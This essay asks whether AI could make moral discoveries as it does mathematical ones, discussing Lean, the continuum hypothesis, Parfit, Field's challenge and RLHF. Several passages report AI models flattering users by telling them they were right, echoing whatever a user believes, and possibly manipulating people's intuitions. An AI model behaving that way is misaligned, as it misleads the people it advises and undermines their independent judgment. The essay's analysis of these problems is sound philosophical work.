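Klowden and Tao give the human example of Edward Nelson, a mathematician who announced in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers, contradict each other. This was far outside mainstream opinion, and in many fields it would have led to years of argument. Instead, someone pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson accepted the correction and withdrew the claim. Klowden and Tao credit this to the foundations that nearly all mathematicians share, which let anyone insist on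 breaking an argument into steps small enough to check against agreed axioms and rules of logic.

A proof assistant's check is only as good as the definitions people give it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that this assumes the natural numbers start at 1. If they start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a proof assistant will correctly certify that the theorem, as written, is false.

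The check also depends on axioms. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, describes a proof as certifying that a conclusion follows from accepted assumptions. A program like Lean can therefore show that a whole profession is wrong about what its assumptions imply, but it can't establish whether those assumptions are true.

Mathematicians also cannot escape this by writing down enough axioms to settle everything. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a list of axioms is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic, and something a program could produce, it leaves some statements about whole numbers unsettled.

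### A question the axioms leave open

The best-known unsettled question is about the sizes of infinite collections. Two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on.

In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor showed that there are more points on a line than whole numbers. Each point corresponds to a decimal. Given any list of decimals, one can write a new one that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new decimal is not on the list, so no list can include every point. The continuum hypothesis is that every infinite collection of points on a line is either the same size as the set of whole numbers or the same size as the whole line.

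Gödel later showed that the standard axioms of set theory can't disprove the continuum hypothesis, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it either, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The axioms for a group are a simpler example of how this can happen. They describe operations that one can combine and undo, but they don't settle whether the order of the operations matters. The turns of a wheel and the turns of a cube both satisfy these axioms, but the order matters only for the cube. Similarly, the continuum hypothesis is true in some mathematical universes that satisfy the standard axioms and false in others.

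An AI could therefore know everything that follows from the standard axioms and still not know whether the continuum hypothesis is true. It could propose a new axiom and prove that the hypothesis follows from it. Lean would then verify that the hypothesis is true if the axiom is. People would still have to decide whether to accept the axiom.

Even people who think that mathematical truths are independent of human minds usually decline to take a side on the hypothesis. Clarke-Doane (2016) argues in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that this is because neither the hypothesis nor its negation seems to belong to the best systematic account of what mathematicians already believe. In a later book, Clarke-Doane argues that disagreement over axioms is at bottom disagreement over intuitions.

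So mathematics also has questions that proof checkers can't settle. It differs from ethics mainly in that more follows from premises nearly everyone accepts.

### Four kinds of moral discovery

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) considers what it would mean if an AI found consistent patterns in human moral judgments. The patterns might reflect something independent of human practice, or they might only describe what people have come to believe. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If moral realism is wrong, there may be nothing independent to find. One obstacle to moral knowledge listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* is that moral disagreements may be only clashes of sensibility. An AI could still work out what people's values commit them to.

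Suppose first that the realists are right. Each kind of mathematical result then has a moral counterpart, and the missing check matters at a different point in each.

One counterpart is a **forgotten argument**. An AI might find an eighteenth-century sermon with an argument about duties to future people that no living philosopher has read. Anyone could confirm that the sermon exists, but nobody has an agreed way to establish that its premises are true. Finding it would therefore only add an argument to a debate, whereas a forgotten proof settles an Erdős problem as soon as someone reads it carefully.

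A **new deduction** from shared premises goes further. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised arguments of this kind about population. Here is a version with invented numbers, where a life at level 0 is just on the edge of being worth living:

- 100 people live at level 10.
- Add 100 people at level 2, without affecting anyone else. Their lives are worth living, so it seems that this makes things no worse.
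- Now put all 200 people at level 7. The total rises from 1,200 to 1,400 and everyone is equal, which seems better.

If both judgments are right and one can chain such comparisons, 200 people at level 7 are better than 100 people at level 10. Repeating the two steps then eventually leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better still. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

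Lean could check this deduction if someone wrote out the premises. An AI that found a new argument of this kind would have discovered a truth about ethics, that certain principles together imply a certain result. The missing check matters at the next step, when people decide whether to accept the conclusion or give up a premise, because the deduction doesn't settle that choice.

Mathematicians face the same choice, but they usually keep the premises. The axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once, implies that one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians kept the axiom and accepted this result. Many philosophers, by contrast, treat the repugnant conclusion as a reason to reject a premise.

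An AI might also find a **case that refutes a principle**, the counterpart of the Jacobian counterexample. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes how philosophers propose a principle such as "maximise net pleasure" and test it on unusual cases. In one familiar case, a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor for organs. If the killing would have no other effects, the principle requires it.

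A program could confirm that the principle has this consequence, just as a program can confirm that two inputs to the Jacobian map give the same output. The equal outputs refute the Jacobian conjecture regardless of anyone's intuitions, but the surgeon case refutes the principle only if the killing really is wrong, and the evidence for that is people's intuition. Carlsmith explains that philosophers give such intuitions some weight but sometimes discard them. They adjust principles and intuitions until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium, and different philosophers can reach different results.

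The last counterpart is a **new basic value**, which resembles a new axiom. Suppose an AI claimed that it is good in itself for a river to keep its course, even if the course never affected any person, animal or plant. Philosophers could test whether the claim fits with other values and work out what it would require. But the claim doesn't follow from anything they already accept, so there is no proof to check, and no experiment could contradict it.

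People could judge an AI's moral claim only by thinking it over and seeing whether they came to agree. They might agree because the claim is true, or because the AI is very persuasive. Carlsmith's main example of a concept that advanced AI must handle well is manipulation, which is especially relevant here because a manipulative AI could change the intuitions that people would use to judge its moral claims.

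### Reasons to expect moral discoveries

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) expects that a superintelligent AI would surpass people at moral reasoning. It could keep a complete record of its moral decisions and search them for inconsistencies. It could also compare the consequences of many ethical theories at once, which no person can do, and it could test different foundational principles and revise its own.

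Searching for inconsistencies is a real check, though a weaker one than Lean's. People tend to judge a treatment more favourably when told that it will save 200 of 600 patients than when told that 400 will die. These descriptions are equivalent, so anyone who approves of the treatment under one and rejects it under the other has made a mistake, and we can know this without knowing any moral truths.

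Other supposed biases are harder to classify. Most parents care far more about their own child than about a stranger's. This could be a distortion that a clear-thinking AI would correct, or an appropriate response to a special duty. Deciding which it is requires a moral judgment, so an AI can't remove the biases first and do the ethics afterwards.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more general argument for optimism. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and being right about the nature of time didn't help anyone do that. Yet people acquired a general ability to reason and, in Bentham's Bulldog's view, used it to learn a good deal of philosophy. General intelligence might bring the same ability to AI, especially if developers deliberately train for it. Bentham's Bulldog sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find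 the right answers to important moral questions.

The argument that machines could acquire moral knowledge in the same way people do depends on people having such knowledge. It will not persuade someone who doubts that, but it challenges anyone who thinks that people know some moral truths and that machines never could.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman for working around the missing check. Developers would train several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simple theories. The developers would test which system did best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust that system's answers in ethics.

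This is the most direct way to use mathematical success as evidence about morality, and it would probably screen out careless reasoners. But it can't distinguish systems that differ only in their moral starting points. Two systems that are equally good at proving theorems and predicting elections would get the same score even if one thinks animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and the other thinks it doesn't matter at all. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent and leave it wrong if it started with the wrong intuitions.

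It is also uncertain how well skill transfers within mathematics. One of the models that reportedly got full marks on the 2026 olympiad problems later powered a system that solved none of First Proof's ten research questions. Ethics is presumably much further from both olympiad problems and research mathematics than they are from each other.

Another suggestion is to have philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and then have the best of those AIs grade their successors. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, just as they can check a factorisation they couldn't have found. But errors can build up as each AI grades the next. Avestimehr and colleagues show that, for discovery in general, an imperfect checker does the most damage when correct new answers are rare.

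Bentham's Bulldog would most trust conclusions that different methods and models agree on. Agreement is good evidence when the sources are independent. But two models trained on much the same human writing may agree because they absorbed the same assumptions, so their agreement on a moral question could just reflect what people already believed.

### Learning what people approve of

The main sceptical argument is about how developers train today's models. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two responses. These people are seldom experts in ethics and often struggle to judge complicated arguments, so training rewards whatever wins their approval, including a confident tone and attractive formatting. Sekatskaya concludes that such a model learns to reflect people's biases and desires rather than to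 follow a coherent set of moral principles.

Lean would reject an invalid proof of a false lemma even if every mathematician believed the lemma. By contrast, if everyone who rated a model's answers believed that slavery was acceptable, training would reward the model for defending it. Nothing in the process would discourage this unless the model noticed a conflict with something else the raters approved of.

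Lu is hopeful about superintelligence but equally sceptical about current models. He thinks their moral statements are predictions of text that serve purposes such as user satisfaction. He notes that these models often tell people seeking advice that they were in the right.

One reply is that children also learn morality partly from the approval of parents and friends. If learning from approval ruled out moral knowledge, people would have none either. A sceptic can answer that people also have their own experiences, such as pain, and can use them to revise what they were taught. Whether models have anything comparable is an open question.

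A second reply is that approval is only one way to train a model. Sekatskaya herself writes that if there are objective moral truths, both humans and AIs could in theory find them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, the moral philosopher Peter Railton suggests trying to make it possible for a machine to learn "the most justified value system", since people don't share a single system they could give it. He thinks people exaggerate what it would take to justify a moral claim.

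Better training may well produce models that argue about ethics more honestly and carefully, but it is less clear what signal would reward them for being right. Carlsmith points out that predictions about technology or politics are hard to check at first, but later events show which were correct. Later events never show which ethical claims are correct. Philosophers can see when they have reached a consensus, but not whether it is true. He also suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to do ethics, in which case teaching an AI to do it might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics.

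Enayat recalls a thought experiment in which the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Mathematicians could test it on thousands of theorems before trusting it with an open problem. Philosophers couldn't test a moral version in the same way, because on the questions that matter most they have no established answers to check it against. They would need to see its arguments and judge the premises for themselves.

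### How anyone could be right about abstract matters

An older puzzle behind this dispute applies to people as much as to machines. Someone who sees a tree believes in it because light from the tree reaches their eyes. Numbers don't reflect light or cause anything. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf therefore questioned how anyone could know about numbers if they exist independently of us.

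Benacerraf assumed that knowledge of something requires a causal connection to it, an idea that most philosophers have since given up. Hartry Field restated the problem without that assumption. Even if mathematicians' beliefs are mostly true and they have some reason to hold them, it would still be remarkable for their beliefs to match facts about remote objects that never affect them. Field argued that if it seems impossible even in principle to explain the match, that undermines the beliefs. Philosophers have since raised the same problem for moral realism.

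AI provers give an unusually clear answer to part of Field's question about why anyone should be right about mathematics. AlphaProof became reliable in Lean because Lean rejected its invalid steps and training then made such steps less likely. This explanation involves only computers and rules, with no contact with a realm of numbers. But it explains only why the system is right about what follows from the axioms. People supplied the axioms, and why anyone should be right about those remains unexplained.

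The results don't settle whether mathematical objects exist, either. A platonist, who believes they do, can say that AI discovered a polynomial map that had always been there. Someone who thinks mathematical objects are a useful fiction can say that AI found out what follows from the rules of the fiction. Both would check the map with the same arithmetic and get the same answer.

Clarke-Doane doubts that Field's demand for an explanation has a clear meaning. It might require that our beliefs be safe, meaning that we couldn't easily have formed false ones by the same method. Mathematical truths presumably couldn't have been different, so if evolution also made our basic mathematical beliefs more or less inevitable, we couldn't easily have been wrong. Evolution might have done so because someone who counts two lions and then three more, but expects to meet only four, is at a disadvantage. Clarke-Doane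 concedes that this is speculative, and that evolution more obviously explains beliefs about nearby objects than beliefs about pure mathematics.

Other philosophers are not convinced that this answers Field. Liggins (2018) argues in *The reality of Field's epistemological challenge to platonism* that Clarke-Doane has misunderstood the challenge. Baras (2017), in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, takes the challenge to be a request for a certain type of explanation and, as the title indicates, thinks realists can provide it.

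Mathematics may have another advantage over ethics, because a successful prediction gives some support to the mathematics behind it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman observed that scientists rely on mathematical principles to explain their observations but never seem to need moral ones. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane replies that this bears on whether mathematical beliefs are justified, not on why they are reliable. Justification is still useful for an AI, since a failed prediction can eventually reveal an error in applied mathematics but not an error about the value of a river.

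The idea of safety also helps explain why a model's moral views deserve less trust than its theorems. With different raters or different books, the same training could easily have produced different moral views. If the moral truths had stayed the same, at least some of those views would have been false. Different training could also have made the model worse at proving theorems, but Lean would still have rejected its invalid proofs.

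Clarke-Doane's own example is a machine that labels sentences as logically valid or invalid. People have independently confirmed its earlier labels. It then labels five more sentences "valid", and someone later learns that it was stuck on that label. Those five sentences may well be valid, but the machine would have given the same label to an invalid one, so its output is no longer a reason to believe them. Much the same applies to a model whose answers match whatever its user thinks. Its answer to a question about right and wrong may be true, but it would have given the opposite answer to a user with the opposite view.

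Some philosophers avoid Field's problem by supposing there are far more mathematical truths than people had assumed. In Mark Balaguer's version, every consistent mathematical theory correctly describes some mathematical objects. The continuum hypothesis is then true of some universes of sets and false of others, and anyone who reasons consistently will be right about something. Field agrees that such a view would meet his challenge.

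In *Précis of morality and mathematics*, Clarke-Doane (2023) defends a similar pluralism about morality. This view would make moral truths easy for an AI to find, since any consistent moral theory would count as true. But a surgeon with five dying patients would still have to choose which theory to act on.
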